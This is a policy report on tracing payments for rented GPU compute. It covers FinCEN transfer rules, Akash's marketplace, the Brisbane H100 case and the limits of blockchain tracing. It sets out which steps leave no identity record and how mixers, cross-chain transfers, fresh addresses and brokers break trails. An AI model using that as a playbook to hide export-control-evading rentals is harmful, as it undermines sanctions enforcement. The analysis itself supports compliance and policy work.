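In a more recent alert, on October 30, 2026, FinCEN warned about foreign agents who instruct money services businesses in the United States to pay a third company abroad, supposedly a supplier or partner. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) reports that when the agent and the recipient are different, it is harder to tell who ultimately benefits and what the money is for. A broker who has such a business pay a cloud company would fit this description. The $8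 billion in potentially suspicious payments covers filings from 2021 through 2025, and nothing in the article links any of it to computing.

### The abandoned $250 threshold

In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the threshold in the 1995 rules from $3,000 to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. The plan, which they kept for six years, would have put far more small payments under the rules. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, $3,000 rents about fifty H100s for a day, and $250 rents about four.

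FinCEN argued that criminals and terrorists were moving money in small amounts. It examined about 2,000 suspicious activity reports from money transmitters between 2016 and 2019 that it linked to possible terrorist financing. The reports covered roughly 1.29 million transfers. The median transfer was about $255, and 99% crossed the US border. In a smaller set of reports about possible fentanyl trafficking, the median was $283. A threshold of $1,000, the highest that FATF recommends, would have missed over 88% of the transfers in the terrorism data.

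FinCEN could study these small transfers only because the transmitters had already found them suspicious and kept the records. The agencies acknowledged this difficulty with the evidence, but answered that other institutions may miss suspicious activity and that some patterns emerge only when investigators put many payments together. That argument applies equally to a buyer who spreads a large rental over many small payments.

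The Justice Department's money-laundering section supported a lower threshold, but in an earlier comment, from 2006, it had also warned that some criminals would split their payments further to stay below it, and that investigators would find those tiny payments hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. The second problem would be worse with GPU rentals, because cloud companies routinely produce streams of small payments.

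The agencies estimated that the rule would cost at least $79.58 million a year, based on 3.3 million hours of work at $24 an hour and excluding new computer systems. The American Bankers Association asked them to drop the plan that November, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020). The agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters feared that the rule would burden small institutions and push people who send money to their families toward less regulated services, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

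Coin Center, a US think tank on cryptocurrency policy, objected on privacy grounds. Its researcher Jason Somensatto argued that a $250 threshold would have subjected ordinary people's everyday transactions to surveillance and that the agencies had not seriously considered the harm to privacy, according to 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Ji Hun Kim, head of the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, called the lower threshold an unnecessary burden on financial institutions.

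Others thought the threshold should go up. It has stood at $3,000 since 1995, and Gayed (2026), in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule*, calculates that it would be about $6,621 today if it had kept pace with consumer prices. Inflation has therefore brought many payments worth less in real terms under the rule.

The agencies withdrew the proposal effective November 9, 2026, ten days before BIS's remote-access rule took effect. They said that more than five years had passed and that the cryptocurrency market and the law had changed, including through a 2025 act on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Any new attempt will need another round of public comment. The withdrawn proposal would also have explicitly brought cryptocurrency under the two rules, although Gayed notes that FinCEN's 2019 guidance already applies the $3,000 threshold to cryptocurrency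 transmitters. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other cryptocurrency proposals, one on wallets that users control themselves.

Lowering the threshold from $3,000 to $250 would have added less information about rented compute than the size of the drop suggests. Comments from 2006 indicate that almost all banks already kept records of every transfer, and many money transmitters recorded transfers of about $1,000 or more. The change would therefore have mattered most for money transmitters, including cryptocurrency exchanges, and for the information one institution passes to the next. It would not have covered card charges or added fields for chips or hours.

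### From a recorded payment to a meaningful one

Almost every bank or card payment for GPU time leaves a record, because financial firms need records to run their business. Software screens most international wires for sanctioned names, but a person looks at very few of them, and normally only after an alert.

How an analyst interprets a payment depends on what other information they have. INF Tech pays its GPU rent to Indosat, a telecom company, so the recipient's name alone would suggest phone or internet service. A smaller payment to a company that rents out only GPUs would be easier to interpret.

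If an analyst asked the hypothetical subsidiary for its invoice, she could work out that the 64 chips come to about a twelfth of the export threshold, but she couldn't tell what other Chinese customers rent in the same data center. With only this invoice, she would probably close the alert.

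## How decentralized GPU marketplaces match, meter and pay

On Akash, an online marketplace for computing power, anyone can look up how many GPUs a customer ordered, at what price and for how long, but the customer appears only as an account address, a string of letters and numbers. A bank's record of a GPU rental, by contrast, identifies the payer but usually not the chips.

Akash is a decentralized compute marketplace whose machines belong to many independent owners. Most have been data center operators, though in early 2026 the network also began signing up people with gaming cards at home (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Akash's software matches owners with customers, holds the customers' money and keeps its records on a blockchain.

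### A day's rental on Akash

Suppose the engineer who rented eight H100s for a day now does so on Akash, at the same $2.50 per chip-hour, or $480 in total. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the steps he would follow.

Customers on Akash Network need credit before they can order. Since March 23, 2026, they have normally paid in ACT, a token worth one dollar of computing. They get ACT by giving up AKT, the network's own cryptocurrency, whose price fluctuates. *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the network's design document for this system, gives the conversion as A = B × P, where A is the amount of ACT created, B is the amount of AKT given up, and P is AKT's average dollar price over the past half hour. At AKT's early November 2026 price of $0.61, about 820 AKT become 500 ACT.

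Unlike a stablecoin, ACT can't be traded or sent to another user. Its holder can only spend it on computing or convert it back into AKT. This helps investigators because the credit can't pass through a series of other accounts before reaching the GPU owner. Someone other than the holder may still have paid for it, since the design lets one account pay and another receive the credit, as when a company pays for an employee. The ledger shows both addresses.

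The engineer then posts an order that states the hardware he needs, his maximum price and any other requirements, such as a region. He also deposits, say, 500 ACT into escrow, an account that the network's software controls. The minimum deposit is about 5 ACT.

Owners' computers detect new orders and respond to them automatically. According to Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service*, the owner's software checks whether the owner's machines include the requested GPU model, have enough free capacity and are in the right region. If so, it reserves the machines, calculates a price and submits a bid with a deposit of 0.5 AKT, which the owner gets back when the bid closes. Most bids arrive within two minutes, so the engineer can choose between suppliers without a salesperson asking who he is.

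Prices are per block, the batch of entries the blockchain adds about every six seconds. At about 600 blocks an hour, the eight chips' price of $20 an hour makes the winning bid about 0.033 ACT per block. When the engineer accepts it, the network records a lease between his address and the owner's.

He now sends the owner a second file, the manifest, which specifies the software, its settings and any credentials needed to download it. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* calls the manifest a public document on the blockchain. The more technical guides contradict this. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that customers send it straight to the owner over an encrypted connection and that the blockchain does not store it.

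Over the day, the network charges the engineer for 14,400 blocks. Transferring tokens at every block would slow the network down, as Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explained before the switch to ACT, so the software keeps a running total. The owner can withdraw what he is owed at any time, so a day's rental can appear as a single payout of 480 ACT, which a monitoring rule that looks for streams of tiny transfers would miss.

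The meter measures rental time, so eight GPUs cost the same for a day whether they sit idle or train a model, and the ledger looks the same in both cases.

When the engineer closes the rental, the software returns his unused 20 ACT. If his deposit had run out first, the software would have stopped his programs.

To turn his 480 ACT into money, the owner has to convert it to AKT in a separate step. According to Akash Network's *Provider Settlement*, a test plan for the new system, he can do this whenever he likes and can convert the proceeds of many rentals together. If AKT has meanwhile risen to $0.75, he gets 640 AKT, and the engineer's leftover credit is worth about 27 AKT. In total, 820 AKT went in and about 667 came out, so an investigator can match the ACT amounts but not the AKT amounts.

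If AKT's price falls so sharply that the AKT customers gave up is worth less than 90% of the ACT in circulation, the creation of ACT pauses under the design, and customers can instead add AKT to their deposits directly.

| Step | On the public ledger | Off the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Buying credit | Payer's and customer's addresses, amounts of AKT and ACT, exchange rate | Names, card details |
| Order | Hardware, maximum price, location requirements, deposit | Purpose of the computing |
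| Bids | Each bidder's address and price | How the bidder set the price |
| Lease | Customer's and owner's addresses, agreed price | Any other dealings between them |
| Running the software | Whether the lease is active, payments from escrow | Manifest, data, connection logs |
| Payout | ACT received, later conversion to AKT | Sale of the AKT for dollars |

Investigators can learn more from this ledger than from a bank message. Anyone could calculate from the order that the eight H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 127,000, without asking the engineer or the owner for an invoice. Different owners can supply groups of machines in one deployment, but the groups share a deployment number, so an investigator can add them up. To find out whether the customer is a company from Shenzhen, the investigator would have to link the address to a person or firm, usually with records from outside the blockchain.

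The accuracy of the hardware data also depends on the owners' honesty, because they publish their own descriptions of their GPUs and locations. Auditors can confirm these descriptions with signed statements on the blockchain, and customers can accept bids only from audited owners. But anyone on the network can act as an auditor, so a statement from an unknown auditor proves little.

Akash's ledger may soon change. In a vote that ended on November 2, 2026, 97.3% of the AKT votes cast favored moving the token from Akash's own blockchain to Solana, a larger one that many projects share. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, notes that the vote covers only the token. Moving the marketplace requires a separate vote, with no date set, and a trial of at least six weeks with 25 or more GPU owners. During the changeover, an investigator may have to follow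 the token on one blockchain and the rental on another.

### Who could check the customer

Customers don't have to give a name to rent on Akash. The documentation describes audits for suppliers but no equivalent for customers. There are still a few points where someone could add a check or already holds useful records.

The most promising is the Console, Akash's website for customers, where someone who doesn't own cryptocurrency can pay by card. The Console then buys AKT on the market, gives it up and credits the customer with ACT. On the blockchain, the payment may seem to come from the Console's own wallet, but the card records contain the customer's identity.

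The design document also describes an optional memo field where the Console can put an invoice or card receipt number. If the Console fills it in, an investigator could start from a rental on the public ledger, ask the Console's operator about the receipt and then ask the card issuer for a name. Few other systems connect the chips, the hours and the payer this neatly. But the field can be left blank, and a check on the website would miss customers who order through command-line software.

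GPU owners could check customers too. An owner doesn't have to bid on every order and can close a lease, which Akash's documentation calls rare. The bidding software can run a pricing script that the owner writes and that consults outside services, so the owner could probably use it to check addresses against a blocklist. But at that stage the order identifies the customer only by an address. The owner learns more once the lease starts, because the manifest names the software and the engineer has to connect to the machine from somewhere. A small owner who earns a few hundred dollars from a rental has little reason to study the software or the connection.

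Under the November 2026 license rule, whether a chip needed a license can depend on what an owner or supplier knows. Automated bidding makes a claim of ignorance more believable, at least for small rentals. The claim would be much less believable if one address rented an owner's entire data center for a year.

### io.net, Render and Aethir

Three other marketplaces work similarly but have different suppliers and customers. io.net combines GPUs from data centers, cryptocurrency miners and individuals, and mainly serves AI developers. Render grew out of visual effects software, and its suppliers mostly use their GPUs to render images and animation. Aethir relies more on companies that already run data centers, which makes it the closest of the three to an ordinary cloud business.

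io.net, Render and Aethir each have their own token (IO, RENDER and ATH), but customers don't necessarily handle it. io.net has also accepted cards and the stablecoin USDC, and Render has sold credits for ordinary money. As on Akash, a customer who pays by card leaves a name with a bank, while the GPU's owner may receive only tokens.

Each of the three has a company or foundation that develops the software or runs the main website. That organization could ask customers for identification, and it can at least log their visits. A 2024 version of io.net's *Privacy Policy* lists users' IP addresses and access times among the data the company may collect automatically, and allows it to disclose personal information without notice when the law requires it. BIS's abandoned proposal would have made US cloud providers collect the same two items. Neither proves identity, since an IP address may belong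 to an office network or a privacy service, but repeated logins from Beijing would be a reason to ask who owns a Singapore customer.

Crypto companies commonly forbid sanctioned people from using their services, but the ban is weak if nobody checks for compliance. It would also miss most of the relevant customers, because an ordinary Chinese AI company is usually not under Treasury sanctions. To follow the November rule, a marketplace would need to ask where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

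Marketplaces have a stronger commercial motive to check suppliers than to check customers. Customers complain if the GPU they rented is slow or doesn't exist, whereas a customer who has paid in advance can hardly cheat the supplier out of the rent.

### The Brisbane servers

The best-known account of Chinese companies using this model is an August 2024 Wall Street Journal article by Raffaele Huang. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reproduces parts of it. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. In June 2024, his company put more than 300 of the servers into a data center in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later, they were running AI software for a company in Beijing.

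According to the article, the platforms Aw and others used gave buyers and sellers a high degree of anonymity. The parties agreed to a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds the terms of a deal and can carry out parts of it automatically. The contract identified them only by strings of letters and numbers, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution* names bitcoin as the currency such brokers used. Aw said even he might not know a buyer's real identity. He and others said Chinese AI companies often made these deals through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

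Large US cloud companies had KYC policies that could make it hard for some Chinese customers to get the most advanced chips. Those customers had a clear reason to prefer a broker who asked fewer questions.

The Brisbane story appears to come mainly from Aw himself. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* attributes the account of the investors to what he told the Journal. None of the retellings names the Beijing company, the price or the platform, or gives a blockchain transaction that an outsider could look up. Aw also had a business to promote. Asia Business Daily reports that he was raising more money from investors in Saudi Arabia and South Korea and planned a cluster of Blackwell chips for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

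The story is still plausible, since INF Tech's rental in Jakarta and ByteDance's in Norway show that Chinese companies have rented thousands of chips abroad, in at least one case through a Singapore subsidiary. But it is uncertain how anonymous the Brisbane deal was. Someone involved evidently knew that the customer was in Beijing, because the newspaper reported it. Similarly, Aw knew that the Singapore company he hoped to supply had a Chinese parent.

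The cluster was also decentralized mainly in how the parties did business. If the servers had eight H100s each, as is usual, there were at least 2,400 chips in one building under one company's control. That looks much more like a direct lease with an unusual payment method than a pool of GPUs from many small owners. The building's operator, the seller of the servers and the investors, who presumably wanted to know who would pay the rent, might each have had records that the blockchain lacked.

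The Journal also described an arrangement for about 400 servers in California and discussed two companies in the business, Edge Matrix Computing and io.net. io.net claimed that it could offer about 40,000 chips on its network, but this figure doesn't show how many were rented, by Chinese customers or anyone else.

Lawyers told the newspaper that the buyers, sellers and middlemen were not breaking any laws. This matches BIS's position at the time, which was that renting out a computer was not an export. Hiding the buyer's identity did not by itself make a lawful rental unlawful.

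Today the answer would depend on where the servers are. At eight H100s per server, the Brisbane cluster's aggregate TPP is about 38 million, more than three times the threshold in the November rule. Anyone who supplied the chips knowing they would serve a Beijing company would need a license. The California servers would probably fall outside the rule if a US company had bought and installed them there.

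Brisbane still appears to be the best-documented case of a Chinese company renting restricted GPUs through a crypto-based marketplace. The larger deals that became public later mostly used ordinary cloud companies. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), for instance, presents ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud as a way to get advanced chips while complying with trade controls. A company that can sign a normal contract has little need for a marketplace. Smaller or better-hidden marketplace rentals may still have taken place, and newspapers are least likely to report those.

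### Capacity, use and revenue in 2026

Akash is small. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an average of 334 GPUs, of which customers were using 84, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the crypto research firm Messari. Both figures had fallen by more than half since the previous quarter. They give a utilization rate of 25%, although TokenPost reports 33.7%. The network had 58 active providers.

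Akash's customers paid $253,250 for leases in those three months, 45% less than in the quarter before. The invented company's rental of 64 H100s for thirty days, at $115,200, would have been almost half of that total. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring paid Nscale about $24 million in 2025, roughly 24 times what Akash's customers would pay in a year at the first-quarter rate.

Many of the 84 GPUs were probably not H100s. Lease revenue works out to about $1.40 per GPU-hour even if all of it is attributed to GPUs, and some of it came from customers who rented only ordinary processors. TokenPost doesn't report how many of the chips were high-end models. Even if all 334 GPUs had been H100s and a single Chinese customer had rented every one, their aggregate TPP would have been about 5.3 million, less than half the export threshold.

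Akash recorded 43,540 new leases in the quarter, 27% more than in the previous one, but on average only 583 were active at a time. Revenue per new lease was less than $6. Most leases were evidently short or cheap, so an investigator looking for one large AI project would have to search through tens of thousands of small jobs, such as websites, game servers and trials of AI agents.

Livepeer, another decentralized network, processes video and increasingly runs AI models. Its customers paid a record $257,300 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026). Together the two networks took in about half a million dollars, compared with an average of $350 million a quarter for Tencent's lease from Oracle.

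Comparable figures for the whole market are hard to find, and companies tend to publicize the most flattering measure. In its review of 2025, Akash Network advertised more than 1,000 deployed GPUs and an average utilization of 60%. A few months later, capacity was a third of that GPU count. Javed, writing for Akash, also highlighted that "all-time compute spend" had reached $5 million in the first quarter. Daodu then reported that compute spending had reached an all-time high in that quarter, but the all-time figure is a cumulative total, and spending in the quarter itself had dropped sharply.

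The token's price is an even worse guide. AKT rose 41.6% in the first quarter while lease revenue fell 45%. At the end of March, the AKT in circulation was worth about $131 million, or around 130 times the network's annualized revenue. AMBCrypto (2026) reported that AKT later climbed to about $0.79, its highest price of 2026 so far, when the network had 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs. People buy a token because they expect it to gain value, which may have little to do with how many GPUs are currently rented.

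io.net's experience in 2024 shows why advertised capacity needs the same caution. Some of the GPUs registered on its network turned out not to exist. Marketplaces that reward suppliers with tokens for connecting hardware give people a reason to invent it, and a program can report that it has an H100 much more cheaply than its owner can buy one. io.net had to tighten its checks. By early 2026 it was claiming more than 300,000 verified GPUs, but a verified GPU is not necessarily a rented one, and the company's utilization was hard to establish from outside.

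Aethir's token, ATH, also appears in the accounts of Axe Compute, a listed US company that rents out GPUs. Quartr's *Axe Compute (AGPU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the company's losses on ATH at $17.4 million for the first half of 2026. Axe Compute expected annual revenue to reach $696 million once it had deployed the hardware for all its signed contracts, which would take until early 2027. Customers had paid $60.8 million in advance by the end of June. These prepayments are the strongest evidence of demand among these figures, but the summary doesn't show how much of the business goes through Aethir's marketplace and how much is ordinary cloud rental.

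Paid use is the measure to start from when monitoring payments, because neither tokens nor GPUs that exist only in a database can train a model. On Akash, at least, outsiders can use the ledger to check the number of leases and what customers paid for them. On marketplaces that publish only a count of connected GPUs, they have to trust the company's figures.

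## Tracing cryptocurrency payments back to a buyer

A public blockchain records every payment in the same way, whether it is fifty cents or $5 million, because the computers that run the network check each transfer against the ledger to make sure nobody spends the same coins twice. US banks, by contrast, have to keep details only of transfers of $3,000 or more.

Cryptocurrency payments don't require names because the network checks only that the sender holds the secret key to the coins, as FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) explained. Anyone can create an address with free software. To link a payment to a name, an investigator usually has to find a company along the payment's path that was required to collect its customers' names.

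### From one exchange to another

Suppose the engineer who rented eight H100s on Akash for a day bought his AKT on an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and moved it to an unhosted wallet, whose keys only he holds. The GPUs' owner sends his earnings to a different exchange and sells them for dollars.

| Step | What the ledger shows | Regulated company that knows a person |
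|---|---|---|
| The engineer's exchange sends 820 AKT to his wallet | Both addresses, amount, time | The exchange knows the engineer |
| The wallet buys credit and deposits it in escrow | Wallet address, deposit, order for eight H100s | None |
| Escrow pays the owner 480 ACT | Owner's address, amount, link to the lease | None |
| The owner converts this to 640 AKT and sends it to his exchange | Both addresses, amount, time | The exchange knows the owner |

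The most useful record in this chain is the engineer's withdrawal, because it connects a customer whose identity the exchange has checked to the address on the lease. An investigator who starts from the lease can trace the coins back one step to the exchange and ask it which customer withdrew them. If the exchange is abroad, the request may have to go through that country's authorities. The exchange's records identify the engineer, but the investigator still has to find out whether he was renting for an employer.

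Tracing the coins further back on the ledger doesn't help, because exchanges commonly pool their customers' coins. A stranger may have deposited the AKT that reached the engineer's wallet. Only the exchange's database shows whose account the withdrawal was charged to.

The engineer has no duty to keep records, because FinCEN does not treat people as money transmitters when they use an unhosted wallet to buy goods or services for themselves. If the owner also uses an unhosted wallet, the rental payment can go through without any regulated company handling it. Anti-money-laundering rules apply when the money enters or leaves the ledger, which could be months before or after the rental.

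### Grouping and labeling addresses

Tracing gets harder when one buyer has many addresses. The standard methods come from Bitcoin, where an address holds money in separate pieces of different sizes, somewhat like banknotes, and a payment uses up whole pieces.

Suppose a company has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.2 at another and owes a GPU owner 0.45. Its wallet software spends both amounts in a single transaction. This requires the secret keys for both addresses, so an analyst infers that one person or firm controls them. If one of these addresses is later spent from together with a third, the third joins the group. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) examined why this simple rule works so well, measuring how much people reuse addresses and how groups merge over Bitcoin's first seven years.

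The company's two pieces total 0.5 bitcoin, so after the 0.45 payment about 0.05 returns to it as change, usually at a new address. An analyst who can tell the change from the payment can add that address to the group and keep following the company's money. One clue is that the payment is a rounder number than the change, because the software has subtracted a small fee from the change.

A wrong guess adds the GPU owner's address to the company's group, along with every other address the analyst has tied to the owner. A few such mistakes can merge the addresses of thousands of unrelated people into one group, which researchers call cluster collapse. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, pointed out that nobody had rigorously evaluated the rules in common use. They collected transactions in which the change was already known, used them to build a better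 prediction method and developed ways to prevent collapse.

A group of addresses remains anonymous until someone labels one of them with a name, which identifies the whole group. An analyst can do this by sending a little money to an exchange and noting the deposit address, and police can do it by copying the records of a service they shut down. Blockchain analysis companies sell access to databases of these labels.

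When coins go into a service and come out somewhere else, analysts also look for a payout soon after the deposit and close to it in value. This is weaker evidence, since several unrelated payouts may fit.

### How often the labels are right

The best-known US court test of blockchain tracing concerned Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed its users' coins to obscure where they came from. By the government's figures, cited in a report by L33tz and Baydakova, it processed nearly $336 million in bitcoin. At the 2024 trial of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, a tracing program made by Chainalysis, the market leader. The defense called it "junk science" with no peer review and no known error rate. The judge admitted the expert testimony, reasoning in part that anyone could check much of the program's work by hand against the public ledger, according to Money Laundering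 News' *Blockchain analysis and related expert testimony admissible in criminal trial* (2024). The jury convicted Sterlingov, and he was sentenced to 12.5 years in prison.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough to link the defendant to the cryptocurrency mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. These rulings make it easier for US prosecutors to use tracing evidence, but they don't show how often such evidence is wrong.

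In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) measured the accuracy and coverage of Chainalysis's labels by comparing them with the records of three illegal services that police had seized: the mixer BestMixer and the drug markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but coverage ranged from 24.54% to 94.85% depending on the service and the measure, and it changed over time. When they added a second company's data, they found the results hard to generalize.

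A label is therefore much better evidence than the lack of one. An investigator can reasonably act on a Chainalysis label that ties an address to an exchange, but an unlabeled address may still belong to a service that Chainalysis knows well.

*Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransomware payments, also found few errors. It checked 1,013 addresses against data from a second analysis firm and flagged eight (0.8%) as probably not ransomware. No complete list of real ransom payments exists, so the check measures agreement between the two data sets more than accuracy, and it would miss any mistake both firms made.

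Labels also arrive late. In early 2024, Chainalysis put illicit cryptocurrency volume for 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later, its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the figure to $46.1 billion, largely because the company had since identified more of the organizations involved. An exchange that screened a payment in 2023 might have found nothing wrong with an address that was labeled as illicit a year later. This delay matters less to an investigator reconstructing a past rental than to a company deciding whether to accept a payment.

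### From Bitcoin to account-based chains

Two of the main methods for tracing Bitcoin, grouping addresses that spend together and following change, mostly don't work on the blockchains that compute networks mostly use. These blockchains work more like bank accounts. On Ethereum, Solana and Akash's own chain, each address has a balance, and an ordinary transfer takes the exact amount from one address. The transfer therefore leaves no change to follow, and there is normally no second sending address to group with the first.

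Address labels and matching by amount and time also work on account-based blockchains. Following money from one account to the next is often simpler than on Bitcoin, because the analyst doesn't have to guess which output was the payment. Accounts also provide a new clue, the source of their first coins. An account normally needs coins to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to fund it before it can make transactions. If ten wallets that rent GPUs all received their first coins from the same private wallet, they probably belong to the same person or group. If the coins came from a large exchange, the shared source is weak evidence, since the exchange funds wallets for thousands of strangers.

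Akash's leases are public, so an investigator doesn't have to infer from timing who paid whom. If a customer keeps renting from one account, the investigator can find his whole rental history there.

The error rates above come from studies of crimes and services that relied mainly on Bitcoin. None of the studies followed payments to a compute network, so how accurately analysts could identify Akash's customers is unknown.

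### What breaks the trail

A mixer takes coins from many people and pays them out from a common pool. The ledger still shows each deposit and each payout, but not which payout belongs to which deposit. If a hundred people put in equal amounts and withdraw them at random times, an analyst with no other information has a one in a hundred chance of picking the right payout for a given deposit.

CoinJoin, a related technique, combines many people's payments in one transaction. An analyst who applied the common-spending rule to it would wrongly treat all the participants as one owner. *Tumbling Down the Stairs* (2025) describes a way to detect a mixing service that tried to make its transactions look ordinary. The method uses "fingerprints", small differences in how wallet programs build transactions, which can reveal the service. Detecting mixing is easier than undoing it, however, and the payer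 may have had an innocent reason for wanting privacy.

Privacy coins such as Monero build similar protection into the currency, which limits what outsiders can learn from the ledger about who paid whom. FinCEN noted that criminals had used such coins to launder bitcoin from the WannaCry ransomware attack. Akash takes payment in its own tokens, so an investigator could still see the rental but might be unable to trace the money's earlier history if it had passed through a privacy coin.

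Transfers between blockchains also interrupt the record, since neither ledger has to include a reference to the other. *LOCARD* (2026) measured how well software could pair a bitcoin payment with the matching payout on Ethereum. The software ranked the correct payout first 15% of the time, in the top ten 72% of the time, and always in the top fifty. A simpler rule-based method did equally well. An investigator with other evidence can use a list of ten candidates, but a top match that is right 15% of the time is weak grounds for a company to refuse a customer's money. This could soon matter for Akash, whose token holders have voted to move AKT to Solana.

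Payees who keep changing addresses also make tracing harder. *Anansi* (2026) describes correspondence with job scammers, one of whom gave a different address for each request and said each was valid for thirty minutes. The paper concludes that grouping by address may fail to connect scams run by the same people. Lawful merchants also use fresh addresses, often one per invoice, to tell which customer has paid.

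When a broker pays for someone else, the trail on the ledger is intact but leads to the broker instead of the buyer. Perfect tracing of the Brisbane payments might have identified only a Singapore subsidiary or a middleman. The evidence linking the payments to the Beijing company would have been in the broker's contracts and bank statements. This is probably the most important gap for GPU rentals, because companies already use brokers and subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons, and no improvement in blockchain analysis would close it.

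Payments by card or account credit don't appear on the blockchain. If a buyer pays by card through Akash's website, the card issuer still has a name on record. Credit that one customer transfers to another inside a company's database is harder to find, because only that company has a record of it.

### The withdrawn proposals on unhosted wallets and mixers

On October 5, 2026, FinCEN withdrew two proposals that would have linked more wallet addresses to names. It said it had considered the comments and was acting under the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. CryptoSlate (2026) reports that the Treasury Department had already listed one of the proposals, the unhosted-wallet rule, as withdrawn in April 2024. The October notice, which Pape (2026) describes in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, formally ended that proposal.

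The December 2020 unhosted-wallet proposal would have applied to banks and money services businesses, including crypto exchanges. For any transfer of more than $3,000 between a customer's account and an unhosted wallet, the institution would have had to verify the customer's identity, keep a record, and collect the other party's name and physical address. It would also have had to report a customer's transfers to FinCEN if they totaled more than $10,000 within 24 hours.

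Most of these reports would have been about customers moving coins to their own wallets, so the "other party" would often have been the customer. The reports would still have helped by giving FinCEN a searchable file connecting names with transactions at many exchanges. An investigator with an address from an Akash lease could have searched that file first, without working out which exchange to ask.

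The engineer's $500 would have been too small to appear in the file. A customer renting 48 H100s for a month would have appeared if he had moved the whole $86,400 to his wallet at once, but not if he had moved $2,880 each day as the bills came due. The proposal also banned structuring, so choosing the smaller amounts to avoid a report would have been illegal.

FinCEN mainly argued that blockchain analysis is "not a panacea". It works less well when people trade directly between unhosted wallets, use anonymizing tools or have no known identity. As an example of what a report might catch, FinCEN said it had observed at least seventeen transfers over $10,000 in 2017 and 2018 between US financial institutions and wallets tied to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

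FinCEN's statistics were less convincing. An industry estimate put illicit activity at about 1% of cryptocurrency volume in 2019. FinCEN countered that it had received suspicious activity reports covering $119 billion that year, equal to 11.9% of the market. But according to a footnote, a significant majority of the $119 billion related to activity before 2019, so comparing it with one year's volume exaggerates the share.

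The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, objected that the reporting would be technically impossible in most cases, because people can pay an address without having a way to learn who owns it. For example, if the engineer's exchange paid the Akash marketplace's escrow directly, the recipient would be software with no physical address. The group also claimed that the rule would have made wallet users collect and report information themselves, but FinCEN's text put those duties on banks and money services businesses, whose customers would have had to supply some of the information.

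FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would have required companies to report much more about each transaction. A bank, exchange or other covered company would have had thirty days to report a customer's cryptocurrency transaction if it had reason to suspect that the transaction involved mixing with a foreign connection. The report would have included whatever the company already had of the customer's name, date of birth, address, email and tax or passport number, along with the wallet addresses, amount, date, transaction code, IP addresses and times.

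FinCEN cited North Korea, which had used mixers to launder money for its weapons programs. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole almost $620 million in a 2022 attack on a network connected to the game Axie Infinity. FinCEN found that a growing share of the money going through mixers probably came from illegal sources, but that exchanges did not regularly report transactions with signs of mixing. It expected reporting them to add little burden, since exchanges already collected similar information.

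The proposal's weak point was its definition of mixing, which covered any way of handling transactions that obscures their source, destination or amount. Examples included splitting a payment into smaller ones, which FinCEN compared to structuring, using addresses only once, and exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. A buyer who split the payment for a large GPU rental across many single-use wallets would have fit this definition well, so the proposal is the closest any US agency has come to requiring reports on split crypto payments.

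But many people use a new address for each payment just to keep strangers from reading their finances, and FinCEN acknowledged that a public ledger can reveal someone's entire financial history. Even an ordinary Akash rental involves exchanging AKT for ACT. That exchange probably wouldn't have counted, since the ledger shows both sides of it, but a cautious compliance officer might have reported it anyway.

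The crypto industry objected strongly. The Blockchain Association argued that the rule could stigmatize legitimate activity and push illicit transactions abroad, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase, Blockchain Association challenge FinCEN’s proposed mixer crackdown*. FinCEN received about 2,000 comments, and Chainalysis was among those who found the proposal too broad, according to CoinDesk's *How the Crypto Industry Responded to FinCEN's Proposed Mixer Rule* (2024). Chainalysis's criticism carries some weight because companies would have needed the kind of tracing software it sells to comply.

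Despite the withdrawals, a US exchange still has to identify its customers and report suspicious transactions, and it will normally have a record of where they sent their coins. But FinCEN won't have a file of wallets to search, so investigators have to work out which exchange to ask, often with the help of commercial wallet labels.

### Small crypto payments and small card payments

Splitting a payment hides a crypto buyer less well than a card buyer. Suppose two customers each spend $86,400 on GPU time in thirty equal payments, one with several cards and the other with cryptocurrency. Each card issuer sees only its own charges, and outsiders see none. The crypto payments are all public, and if they came from a single wallet, splitting them achieved nothing, because anyone can add them up years later without a subpoena.

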